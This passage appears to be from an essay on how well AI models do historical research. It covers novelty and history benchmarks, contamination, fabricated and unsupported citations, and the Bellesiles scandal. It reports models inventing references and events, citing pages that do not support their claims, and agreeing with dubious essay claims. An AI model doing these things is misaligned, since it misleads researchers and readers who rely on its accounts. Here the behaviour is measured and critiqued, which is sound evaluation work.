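Model judges can also get a novelty rating wrong while giving good reasons for it. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 machine learning ideas that conference reviewers had already scored, and gave each model the ideas with summaries of related work. The models' explanations covered most of the reviewers' arguments and seldom included anything invented. But no model identified any of the ideas that the reviewers considered not novel at all, and even the best models' scores differed from the reviewers' by an average of 0.93 on a five-point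 scale. Going by the published distribution of scores, answering "somewhat novel" every time would have given an average error of only 0.86. Schopf and Färber warn that the benchmark favours technical novelty and leaves out the humanities, among other fields.

Experts may be better at the narrower question of whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put this question to twelve models, which approved 74% of the proposals that conference reviewers had considered unsound. A stricter instruction reduced that to 20%, but the models then recognised only 36% of the sound ones.

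Ho and colleagues also had 12 researchers judge 327 of these proposals without seeing any results. Going by the published percentages, they agreed with the original reviewers, who had read the full papers, on about 80% of the proposals, compared with about 56% expected by chance. The benchmark leaves out borderline cases, which makes agreement easier. Even so, it seems experts can often tell from a plan whether the method could work. A historian could probably do the same with the Aldercombe thesis, noticing, for example, that a proposal based entirely on rioters' testimony could never show when the overseers cut relief. But the historian would learn little from this about whether the thesis is new or important.

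Even perfect ratings of single ideas would miss faults that appear only in a collection. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for new ideas. Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas connected separate bodies of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. An editor might reasonably admire the first proposal to connect the history of food riots with the history of poor relief, but tire of the formula after forty such proposals. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models tested, also labelled the ideas, though its labels agreed closely with human checks. Bao's team found, by a different measure, that reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as human ones, so the narrowness may depend on the task.

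All these judges are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer models may well do better.

### What an equivalent trial in history would involve

*Chronos* (2026), which introduces an AI assistant for historians, argues that no single number can capture the most important contributions in history and that expert historians have to judge them. The Stanford studies suggest that the timing of expert judgment matters a great deal. Testing whether this holds in history would require repeating the experiment with archival research instead of computer research.

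1. Historians and a model write theses about the same periods, on the same form. Each states the claim, what historians currently believe, which records to consult, and what finding would count against it.
2. The organisers put all the theses into one style. One panel rates them blind for novelty, importance and the chance that they will hold up, and a second panel searches for earlier versions of the same argument.
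3. The organisers randomly assign the theses to historians who know the period, and each historian spends a month on the records.
4. Each historian writes a short article, attaches images of the documents, and states separately whether the evidence supported the thesis, counted against it or could not settle it.
5. A new panel rates the results blind. Both rounds of rating include a few unchanged theses, to detect any shift in standards.

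Nobody seems to have run such a trial. The closest thing in historical research is a blind test in *TimeCapsule* (2026), where two experts read generated Victorian passages alongside real ones and came to think that some of the real ones looked machine-made. It tested whether experts recognise Victorian prose, and no one had to carry out a historical argument.

Copying the Stanford design exactly would not work, partly because a historical thesis can be wrong and still lead to excellent research. Suppose the assigned historian discovers that the Aldercombe overseers had increased relief that summer. The thesis is wrong, but an article on why people rioted in a parish with generous relief might be better than the one planned. The judges would need to score the thesis and the article separately, or they could credit a bad thesis for the work of a good historian.

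Historians also change their questions as they read. The Stanford team banned changes to the central method, but a historian who stuck to the assigned thesis whatever the evidence showed would be doing poor history. The best compromise is probably to require historians to give a verdict on the original thesis and then let them follow the evidence. Giving some theses to two historians who work separately would show how much the result depends on the historian.

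Keeping the judges blind may be difficult. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers identified 79% of AI-written proposals and 72% of human ones. Rewriting everything in one style should help, as it did at Stanford, but the organisers should still ask the judges to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each piece, and check whether those guesses affected the scores. The historians doing the archive work might also guess, and put less effort into a thesis they believed came from a machine.

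The final scores would still be opinions. In the Stanford study, reviewers could see from the experiments whether a method beat its rivals. Archive work might settle whether the Aldercombe overseers cut relief, but the last panel would still have to judge how well that explains the riot. The trial would therefore test whether scores given before the archive work agree with scores given after it.

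Such a trial would also take a lot of work. The Stanford study was too small to establish whether the final difference of about 0.56 points in the overall score was real. Its significance tests suggest that scores for finished ideas had a standard deviation of about 1.1. With the same spread, a trial would need roughly 60 theses on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. At a month per thesis, 120 historians would do a combined ten years of full-time archive work.

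A smaller trial could still test whether experts can pick out good theses at all, which is the question that matters most to supervisors, funders and editors. It would not matter who wrote the theses. About 47 theses would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between ratings made before the archive work and ratings made after it.

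## Whether history benchmarks measure historical reasoning

A trial of that size would take years, but researchers can score a new model in an afternoon with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Models get nearly full marks on some history benchmarks and less than 30% on others. Much of the difference comes from what each benchmark gives marks for.

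### Present, absent or inferred

The best-known early test is *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (2024), by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues. It has about 36,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from Seshat, a databank of what scholars know about more than 600 past societies. Each question names a society, a period and a feature such as writing, and the model must choose whether the feature was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. "Inferred" means that the evidence is only indirect, so the questions also test knowledge of how direct the evidence is.

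GPT-4-Turbo, the best of seven models, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The same model had scored 95.8% on a standard test of high school world history.

The 46% is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for each of the four possible answers. Someone who always answered "present" would score 25% on this measure, although "present" is the right answer 47% of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a web page with the models' individual answers, gives the share of all questions that each model got right. GPT-4-Turbo got 53% right, only six points better than always answering "present". Llama 3.1 70B got slightly more questions right than GPT-4-Turbo but scored five points lower on balanced accuracy.

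Hauser and colleagues concluded, without testing any experts, that the models fell short of expert knowledge. A historian of Rome might do badly on questions about the Chuuk Islands. One of the researchers, Maria del Rio-Chanona, went further in PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert-level global history knowledge*, saying that models were "not yet up to the task" of doctoral-level inquiry. Picking one of four answers involves little inquiry, so the test is weak evidence for or against that claim. The team planned to test newer models, but Stanford's page still lists only the original seven.

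### Two ways to mark the same answer

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (April 2026) comes much closer to what historians do. It covers the examinations that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. Six historians each wrote 100 questions, of which 400 in total were kept after checking. Ninety ask what a term means, 150 ask for facts, and 120 call for historical reasoning, such as explaining what was distinctive about the examinations under the Yuan dynasty. The other 40 ask for an examination essay like those candidates wrote at the time. The historians also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 for each question.

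A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A fact is worth 3 points, reasoning from evidence 4, connecting the views of different scholars 5, and an overall evaluation 1. Some mistakes cost points, including 5 for inventing a source. If $B$ is the number of points earned, $P$ the number deducted and $T$ the total available, then

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{B-P}{T}\right).$$

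Suppose a similar rubric for the Aldercombe riot had eight facts, one inference from evidence and one criterion on what historians have argued, for a total of 33 points. An answer with five of the facts and the inference would earn 19 points. If it also cited an invented examination of Thomas Pike, it would lose 5 points, fewer than it would lose for leaving out two facts, and score 14 out of 33, or 42%.

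The researchers also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, to measure how similar each answer was to a historian's reference answer. Seventeen of the 18 models produced usable scores on the first three kinds of question. Similarity scores ranged only from 70.2 to 75.0, while rubric scores ranged from 2.7 to 28.1. The table's last column shows the rubric score after a change of instructions, described below.

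| Model | Similarity | Rubric score | Rubric score, structured instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 75.0 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 73.2 | 22.8 | 36.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 72.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5 | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 11.1 | 15.7 |

Llama-4-Scout's answers were slightly more similar to the historians' than Qwen3-235B's were, but earned a tenth of the points. Anyone choosing a model by similarity would have picked Qwen3-Max, which ranked ninth of the 17 models on the rubric.

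Similarity scores of this kind tend to fall close together whatever the texts, so the narrow range alone doesn't show that the measure failed. The two measures have a correlation of about 0.45 across the 17 models, so similarity carries some information. But a fluent wrong answer can also score well on similarity if it covers the right subject in the right vocabulary.

### What the points are for

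The rubric is clearly the better measure, but it measures less than its name suggests. By the published point values, more than 60% of the points on the historical questions are for stating particular facts. Less than 2% are for connecting scholars' views, because only 97 of the 10,891 criteria concern it. Like many rubrics developers use in training, this one mostly rewards answers for including particular content.

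Under structured instructions, which told the models to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved, and to set out any scholarly disagreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score doubled from 13 to 26 and Kimi K2's rose by more than 13 points. These instructions contained no information about Chinese examinations, so the models must have left out a lot that they could have said under the plain instructions. A low score under the plain instructions therefore partly measures how much detail a model gives without being asked.

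Some low scores reflect real mistakes. For example, several models confused the "metropolitan examination" of the Ming and Qing dynasties with an earlier examination with a different name. A historian would call this an anachronism, and it would spoil an argument about how the examination system changed.

The researchers also broke the results down by type of criterion. Gemini 3 Pro met 49% of the criteria for overall evaluation but only 12% of those for integrating viewpoints. No model met more than 23% of the criteria for integrating viewpoints, and most met between 2% and 12%. The researchers conclude that models can tell a coherent story but struggle to resolve conflicting records.

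The criteria don't quite test this claim, though it may be right. The study defines integrating viewpoints as including recent scholarship, presenting the main academic positions and connecting them. One sample question is about how scholars have related the examinations to social change between the Tang and Song dynasties, and an answer earns five points for mentioning that the Japanese historian Naitō Konan saw a fundamental transformation. Those points depend on whether a model has learned Naitō's name and thesis, not on how well it can weigh two conflicting chronicles. The criteria therefore mix knowledge of the literature with the ability to reconcile evidence, whereas the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* recommends defining precisely what a benchmark measures and controlling for everything else.

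In a second contrast, Qwen3-Max scored 87 for its imitation examination essays and 18 on the historical questions. The size of this gap means little because the two tasks have different rubrics and penalties. The essays are graded on whether the opening, elaboration and other parts are in place, which nearly every model got right, and on whether the style suits the dynasty. An essay that breaks the examination rules, for example by writing out a character from an emperor's name, loses 60 points, because a real candidate could have been disqualified for it. The gap still suggests that models can learn formal rules very well.

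### The judge and the missing questions

The researchers chose their judge by comparing six models with human experts on 50 sampled answers. DeepSeek-R1 agreed most closely with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.77. This is much higher than the agreement Bornmann's team found among peer reviewers, although people should find it easier to agree on a checklist than on a paper's overall quality. Choosing the best of six models on such a small sample also probably inflates the winner's correlation slightly.

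A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models tested, and it came second on the historical questions with 26.9. There is no evidence of cheating, but model judges may give higher scores to answers that resemble their own, and the study doesn't report a check for this. The top few scores are also too close for the order to be reliable. The paper's main table gives Gemini 3 Pro 26.7, which would put it fourth, but a more detailed table gives it 29.3, which would put it first.

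The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. The historians discarded any that were too easy, too subjective, or so contested that they couldn't write stable criteria. Where scholars disagreed but the options were clear, the reference answer lists the different views. This selection makes marking more consistent, but it removes many of the questions on which historical judgement matters most. The historians would probably have discarded the question of why the crowd gathered at Aldercombe. The benchmark mainly tests the first three of the five levels of a claim. It does little to test whether an interpretation is better than its rivals or whether a result is new.

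### How historians did on the same test

About 20 history professors and doctoral students provided a comparison that the 2024 test lacked.

| | Terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians, from memory | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Historians, with reference works | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |

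The best models did slightly better than professional historians working from memory, who scored 29, and much worse than historians with books. That comparison makes the paper's warning that even top models barely approach 30 in the main results less alarming.

Even with reference works available, the historians missed nearly two fifths of the points overall and nearly half on the factual questions. They probably left out details that a colleague had put in the rubric, rather than misunderstanding the examinations so badly, so a score of 60 may be close to what a very good answer gets.

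The comparison with the second group is unfair because the models had no specialist reference works. The researchers gave them passages from Chinese Wikipedia, but on average this helped less than the structured instructions did, and the passages often lacked the relevant detail. A fairer test would let a current model search the same books and articles as the historians. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the sketchbook problem by searching, and a test of what it remembered would not have measured that ability.

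### An exam that newer models pass

The newest models tested on these two benchmarks date from 2025, and no one seems to have published scores on either for GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. History has few tests in general. In *Reasoning4Sciences*, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 disciplines and found fewer evaluation resources in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, and no reasoning model built specifically for history or archaeology.

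In the most recent study, *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history exams from the Polish *Matura*, which students take at the end of secondary school. The exams combine short questions about documents, maps and pictures with an essay of at least 600 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. Every model scored at or above the 94th percentile of human candidates.

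A model with a high total score can still have specific weaknesses. On a question about which of three documents was written first, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest total, failed all three attempts. On another question, about two fragments of a chronicle, six of the eight models were wrong on every attempt. They relied on what the fragments described and ignored who had written them and when. Reading Thomas Pike's examination as a description of the riot, and forgetting that he was under arrest when he gave it, would be the same sort of mistake.

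The essay results are more worrying. Some topics state a dubious claim that candidates are meant to dispute, such as that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 agreed with such claims in two thirds of its essays and properly disputed them in only 11%. The much older GPT-4o disputed them in 67%. Yet GPT-5.4's essays averaged about 14.9 out of 15, and GPT-4o's about 13.5. Across all the models, essays averaged 14.68 when they took the wrong side and 14.69 when they took the right one.

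Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essay marks reward fluency over historical thinking. This is slightly too strong, because the marking scheme also gives credit for knowledge, and an examiner may reasonably reward a well-argued case on either side. But the mark then can't show whether a model knew which case was better. The figures on disputing claims seem to rest on about nine essays per model, so they are a poor guide to whether newer models are generally more agreeable. The newer model from Grok's developer disputed such claims more often than its predecessor, while the newer models from the other three companies did so less often.

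### Whether the models had seen the answers

The *Matura* papers and their official answers are online, so contamination could explain some of the high marks. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, examines this problem across five history benchmarks. Scores fall sharply as tests move from contaminated to decontaminated questions, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open-ended answers. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognising patterns but that the leading ones still cannot reason historically.

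The conclusion rests on models from 2025 or earlier, and comparing different tests makes it hard to separate the causes. GPT-4-Turbo scored 95.8% on high school history but 46% on Seshat. Both tests are multiple choice, so open-ended answers can't explain the drop. Seshat covers more of the world, but it also asks about more obscure matters and uses a stricter score.

The *Matura* results also suggest that two of the three falls may be shrinking. Most of the exam's questions need a written answer, and about half the material is Polish history. Weaker models scored up to 10.8 points lower on the Polish questions than on the global ones, but the two leading models scored only slightly lower.

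Contamination is harder to rule out. The models averaged 88.0% on the 2023 *Matura* paper, 93.1% on the 2024 paper and 88.8% on the 2025 paper. If they had simply memorised the answers, they should have done best on the 2023 paper, which has been online the longest. The human averages hardly changed, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the pattern. This counts against simple memorisation, though a model might still have benefited from general practice on exams of this type.

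Developers usually remove exact copies of test questions from their training data, but reworded copies get through. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained a small open model on exact or reworded copies of half the questions in a benchmark. On some benchmarks, reworded copies raised its performance by about 20%, as much as exact copies did. The improvement extended to the half it had not seen, but usually not to other benchmarks of the same skill. The model had become better at that particular test.

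Those experiments used programming tasks and logic puzzles. In history, contamination is harder even to define. The reference answers to the Chinese examination questions are based on 125 published works and collections of documents, so a model trained on the same scholarship has in effect been trained on the answers. Hauser and colleagues regard contamination as less serious for their own test because it mainly measures whether models retain facts. That is a fair defence of a knowledge test, but it doesn't help a test of reasoning. The rubric can't distinguish a model that repeats Naitō's argument from one that worked it out from the sources, because both give the same answer.

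### Contested events

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) focused on the kind of disagreement that the Chinese benchmark mostly leaves out. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, they collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and paired a factual account of each with a revisionist one promoted by a government or political movement. They asked five medium-sized models to write about each event in 11 formats, including museum labels, news articles and speeches. Three model judges decided by majority whether each text was closer to the factual account.

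With neutral instructions, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral-7B) of the texts were not. When the instructions explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the share rose to between 81% and 97%.

The second result mainly shows that these models follow instructions. This is dangerous if the user wants propaganda for a museum wall, but a teacher might legitimately want the official Soviet version of an accident to discuss in class. The first result is more relevant to a historian who asks an honest question, but it mixes different kinds of failure. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet authorities hid it. When one model was asked to write a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident of that year, it invented a dam burst, a story no government had promoted.

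The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-4.1-mini was given neutral instructions, one judge rated 8% of its texts non-factual and another rated 28%, though all three judges agreed on which models were best and worst. No professional historians helped compile the dataset, and Ortu and colleagues present it as a starting point for experts to refine.

"Contested" also has a different meaning in this test. The Soviet government denied the Kyshtym disaster despite the evidence, so one side of that dispute was wrong. A test that labels one account factual and the other revisionist can't represent a disagreement like the one between Thompson and Bohstedt.

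*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, marks answers in a way that might suit such questions better. Its researchers had found earlier that readers could tell real historical passages from a model's imitations when they saw the two side by side, but not necessarily when they rated a passage alone. They therefore have a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare answers in pairs, without labels showing which is authentic. For harder questions, they use many such comparisons to build a scale of quality, much as chess ratings come from match results. The judge follows a rubric for each question but no longer scores an answer by adding up facts.

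A reader who found the Aldercombe explanation convincing on its own might notice how thin it was when comparing it with a page of Griffin. But this method needs a trusted answer, and a historian who asks a model for something new doesn't have one.

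## Whether checking sources exposes a false account

When there is no trusted answer to compare an account with, readers can usually check its footnotes. This check doesn't depend on anyone's taste or on how well the account reads, but it catches some failures much better than others. A model, like a human historian, may cite a document that does not exist, misreport one that does, draw the wrong conclusion from one it reports correctly, or leave out documents that count against its account.

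### Documents that do not exist

The International Committee of the Red Cross runs some of the world's most used research archives. In December 2025 its *Important notice* warned the public that archival references from chatbots may include invented catalogue numbers and document descriptions, and even platforms that have never existed. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, gives the "Journal of International Relief" as an example. He also reports the Library of Virginia's estimate that 15% of its emailed reference questions now come from ChatGPT. Only some of those questions contain invented references, so the 15% is not a rate of fabrication.

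Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". Finding a document once proves that it exists, but proving that it doesn't requires looking everywhere it could be. That is nearly possible for published work, because many libraries hold copies and large databases list them. Even so, Naboulsi needed a laborious procedure to write questions about works that certainly did not exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for each candidate, rejected it on any partial match, and then ran a second check for works with a similar meaning.

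There is no comparable list of every paper in every English record office. Thomas Pike's examination would be a single document. It might be in a bundle that the catalogue describes in one line, or in another county because the magistrate lived across the border. A librarian at Michigan State University explains in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* that she can only say where she would expect to find a real article and confirm that it isn't there.

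This reasoning is much weaker for archives. To take some invented figures, suppose a reader gives a cited item a 50% chance of existing. If a search would find a real article 99% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 1%. If a search of the record office's catalogue would find a real examination only 40% of the time, a failed search lowers it only to about 38%.

Models that search the web invent fewer references than models that answer from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that, without web search, the models invented between 10% and 98% of the biomedical references they gave, and the one with the lowest rate answered only about half the time. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, most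 of them with web search, and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited had apparently never existed. In a second test across 32 fields, theology had the most dead links (11.4%) and business the fewest (5.4%). When three models could use a small link-checking program and correct themselves, dead links fell below 1%. These systems date from 2025. The problem of invented web addresses now looks largely soluble, but a link checker can't test a reference to a bundle of papers in a record office.

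Easy checks also help only if somebody does them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references in scholarly databases. The share with no match was stable until late 2022 and then rose. From that rise, they estimate that papers in four large collections contained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The rate was highest, at 1.91%, in the Social Science Research Network. When they followed biology preprints into journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

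### Documents that say something else

Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students write for Wikipedia, checked the sources in articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the articles had invented sources, fewer than the organisation expected. But more than two thirds contained claims that were missing from the real, relevant sources they cited.

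In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in research reports by 14 models with web search. At least 94% of the links from leading companies' models worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. More searching made the citations less reliable. GPT-5.4's rate of supported claims fell from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

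In this strict test, a model judged the claims and counted uncertain ones as failures. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences that the writer never meant the citation to cover. The test also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Still, a reader who only clicked the links to see whether they looked right would have missed nearly all of these errors.

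Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a sensible remedy. The organization asks anyone whose text the detector flags to quote the source paragraph behind each claim, and keeps the text off Wikipedia if they can't. For an archival document, the equivalent would be a photograph of the page. The person making the claim then has to find the evidence, and a reviewer can check in minutes what would otherwise take a day in the reading room.

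Historians misreport documents too. In *Arming America* (2000), Michael Bellesiles of Emory University argued that few Americans owned guns before the middle of the nineteenth century. As evidence, he cited a list that he said showed exactly one hundred firearms among the roughly one thousand people of the Massachusetts Bay Colony in 1630. Lindgren (2002), in *Fall from Grace*, explains that the list dates from 1628 or 1629 and covers the arms that the company planned to ship for its first hundred men. He points out that the previous page lists clothes for a hundred men, which likewise can't be a count of everything the colonists owned.

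Critics can also misread a source. Bellesiles wrote that 57% of Connecticut's troops in 1746 had no guns. Katz, Gray and Ulrich (2002), three outside historians whom Emory appointed to investigate his research, found in *Report of the Investigative Committee in the matter of Professor Michael Bellesiles* that about 81% of the men in the surviving returns were armed. They suspected that he had taken the figure for one badly armed company and applied it to all the troops. Lindgren had accused him of swapping the numbers of armed and unarmed men, but the committee read the original letter and found that 57 men in that company had lacked guns.

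### Accurate footnotes and a wrong conclusion

Katz and colleagues found that the footnotes in *Arming America* were extensive and accurate for most of the militia evidence, but Bellesiles misinterpreted the records. One table presents Massachusetts militia returns as a count of privately owned guns, but officials had counted only the guns that men brought to the annual muster, where the militia assembled for inspection.

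In Lindgren's example, half the men attend a muster and 90% of those have guns. Bellesiles's method would put gun ownership at 45%, because it treats everyone who stayed home as unarmed. Old men and rich men were the most likely to stay away, and the rich were more likely than others to own a gun. Many people also owned light guns for shooting birds, which were useless in battle and would not have counted at a muster.

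A reader could follow the footnote to the return, confirm every number and still accept the wrong conclusion. To see the error, the reader has to know what a muster was for. Pike's testimony about the Aldercombe riot has the same weakness.

### Evidence left out

Sanjurjo has spent a year using a model to read the Havana prison registers. He finds it fast and mostly accurate, but it sometimes skips a note in the margin, a second offence, or the short line recording a prisoner's death. Someone has to go back to the page to find these omissions. They may also suit the kinds of stories that models tend to produce. When his team asked for biographies of the prisoners, the drafts kept turning into tales of struggle and redemption, which the registers rarely support.

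The most serious finding against Bellesiles also concerned an omission. His main evidence came from probate inventories, which list what people owned when they died. According to his table, only 14.7% of inventories from 1765 to 1790 included a gun. But in a well-known collection of 919 inventories from 1774, compiled by the historian Alice Hanson Jones, about half did.

Bellesiles had written in a 1996 article that he was integrating Jones's collection into his study. When a reviewer noticed the conflict, he replied that he had left it out because colonial governments were handing out arms at the time, which would have inflated the count. That choice might have been defensible if he had told his readers, but the table's label gave the years as 1765 to 1790 and mentioned no exclusion. Katz and colleagues concluded that if he had silently dropped the years when arms were being handed out because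 they showed too many guns, he had "willingly misrepresented the evidence", and they found evidence of falsification in how he built the table. They also criticised his work on the Vermont and Rhode Island records but did not find intentional fabrication there.

Bellesiles's critics found the problem by counting guns again in the original records, since no footnote could have revealed the missing inventories. In Vermont, Lindgren found 70 estates with guns beyond the 45 Bellesiles had listed. The committee sent a research assistant to the Massachusetts archives, where she found guns in 10 of 133 inventories from Suffolk County in 1830–31 (7.5%) and 9 of 100 from Plymouth County in 1858–59. Bellesiles's figures for the nearest categories were 20.8% and 19.2%, though the comparison is rough because he never defined his categories. His early figures were too low and his later ones apparently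 too high, and both errors supported his argument that gun ownership had grown.

The recount left some questions open. Bellesiles listed San Francisco among his sources, but the earthquake and fire of 1906 had destroyed the city's probate records. He later said he had probably read them in Contra Costa County, and the committee could neither prove that he had invented the research nor accept his explanation. The committee also could not tell whether one militia source had never existed, had been cited incorrectly, or had been mislaid.

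One warning sign was visible without visiting an archive. The frontier was the only region below the 14.7% average, and only by half a point, so the other regions must have contributed very few inventories. Lindgren calculated that sixteen southern counties could have supplied no more than about 200 over 26 years, although one large county would have had that many in a few years. The published table gave no sample sizes, which made the problem much harder to notice.

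The 1996 article won a prize for the best article in its journal that year. In April 2001 the book won Columbia University's Bancroft Prize, whose criteria include "impeccable scholarship", although critics had been discussing its errors online since at least January. Columbia withdrew the prize in December 2002, in an announcement printed in History News Network's *The Bancroft and Bellesiles* (2002). Bellesiles had already resigned, saying he could not teach in a hostile environment, according to Emory Magazine. Exposing the faults in his table took about six years, even though guns in early America attract far more hostile readers than most subjects do. A false account of the Aldercombe riot would probably have no hostile readers.

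### How many footnotes to check

*Arming America* has more than 120 pages of footnotes, and even the committee did not try to check them all. Most reviewers check a few. Suppose an account has 60 footnotes, of which 3 are false, and a reviewer picks 5 at random. The reviewer misses all three false ones only if they are among the 55 left unchecked, and the probability of that is

$$\frac{55}{60}\times\frac{54}{59}\times\frac{53}{58}\approx 0.77.$$

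The reviewer has only a 23% chance of catching at least one false footnote. Checking 20 footnotes raises that chance to 71%, and reaching 95% requires checking 38. If each archival document takes a day to check, 38 footnotes would take nearly two months of work.

A clean check is also easy to overrate. Even if six of the 60 were false, a reviewer who checked 20 would find nothing wrong about 8% of the time, so a clean result wouldn't be very surprising.

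Reviewers can do better by choosing which footnotes to check. If the whole argument depends on Pike's examination, it is worth spending a day on that document but not on most of the others. But an author or a model could then take special care over the footnotes that look most important. A few random checks would keep some chance of catching false footnotes among the rest. The calculation also assumes that a check always reveals a false footnote, which is reasonable for an invented document but too optimistic for the muster returns.

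### Software that checks references

Software can check every footnote, but someone has to deal with its mistakes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five programs that look up each reference in scholarly databases. They used 104 references, 33 of which were faulty.

| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
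|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

If RefChecker did equally well on the account with 60 footnotes, it would flag about 32 of them, including nearly all of the three false ones. A reviewer who checked 32 at random would find 1.6 of the three on average. The program is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but it would also flag about half of the sound references.

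A checker's score also depends on what counts as a fault. In *HALLMARK* (2026), about a quarter of the faulty references were to real works but contained mistakes such as the wrong venue or an incomplete list of authors. When the researchers counted flags on these references as false alarms, 16 of the 20 configurations they tested changed rank, and a different one came first.

Language models have done badly at judging references. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search classified 100 references, half of them valid, and averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting nearly every reference. Newer models may well do better.

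Errors in checking software can make fabricated citations look more common than they are. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected that figure in November. The software had garbled references while extracting them from PDF files, and had recovered none from 16 of the papers. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%.

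Nine of the 13 fabricated references combined parts of real publications with invented authors and altered titles. Two had the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm them. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries. One paper contained seven of the 13 fabrications among its 336 references. A reader who checked 20 of the 336 references at random would have had about a 65% chance of missing all seven.

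The larger problem for historians is that these databases list books and articles, so a program would fail to find Pike's examination whether or not it existed. İlter's audit at least separates references that the software searched for and did not find from references it could not check. Most archival footnotes belong in the second group, and reporting them as not found would make honest historians look fraudulent.

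Another approach is to let a model cite only from a fixed set of sources. *Paper Pilot* (2026) tested this and found no invented references among 168. Without the restriction, the smaller of the two models also invented no references, but only because it cited nothing while writing confidently about all 60 topics planted as traps. With the restriction, it did this on only two of them. Both versions would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only invented references.

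### Records of claims and searches

Bellesiles's critics had to start again partly because his notes recorded so little. He told the committee that he drew a line down a yellow legal pad, then marked one side for each file he opened and the other for each file that contained a gun. A flood destroyed most of these pages, but even intact ones would not have shown whose estates he had counted.

A better record would show who asserts each thing and on what basis. Baillie's *Plausibly Historical?* describes a format called the Structured Assertion Record, in which each entry has the form "X says this, based on Y", and Y can be another entry. For Aldercombe, the model says that the cut in relief caused the riot, based on Pike's statement that the overseers stopped his family's relief. The entry for Pike's statement is in turn based on a clerk's record of the examination. This layout makes it obvious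 that the model, not Pike, made the causal claim.

Filling in such records takes a lot of work. Baillie thinks models could help, but warns that historians' references are often ambiguous. One footnote may cover three statements or only the last, and a historian may cite a book to disagree with it. There is also no agreed test of how well models identify who is asserting what.

Sanjurjo's team already does something similar with the Havana registers. Each value in the database carries the model's name and version, the date, and whether a person has verified it. The team puts what the model read on the page and what it inferred in separate fields, and adds corrections without erasing the earlier version.

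The team also has each page read twice, separately. The overlap between the two readings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose one reading finds 90 marginal notes, the other finds 80, and 72 appear in both. If the readings miss notes independently, the pages contain about $90 \times 80 / 72 = 100$ notes. Together the readings found 98, so about two are still missing. Two readings by the same model would probably skip some of the same faint notes, and the true number would then be higher than the estimate.

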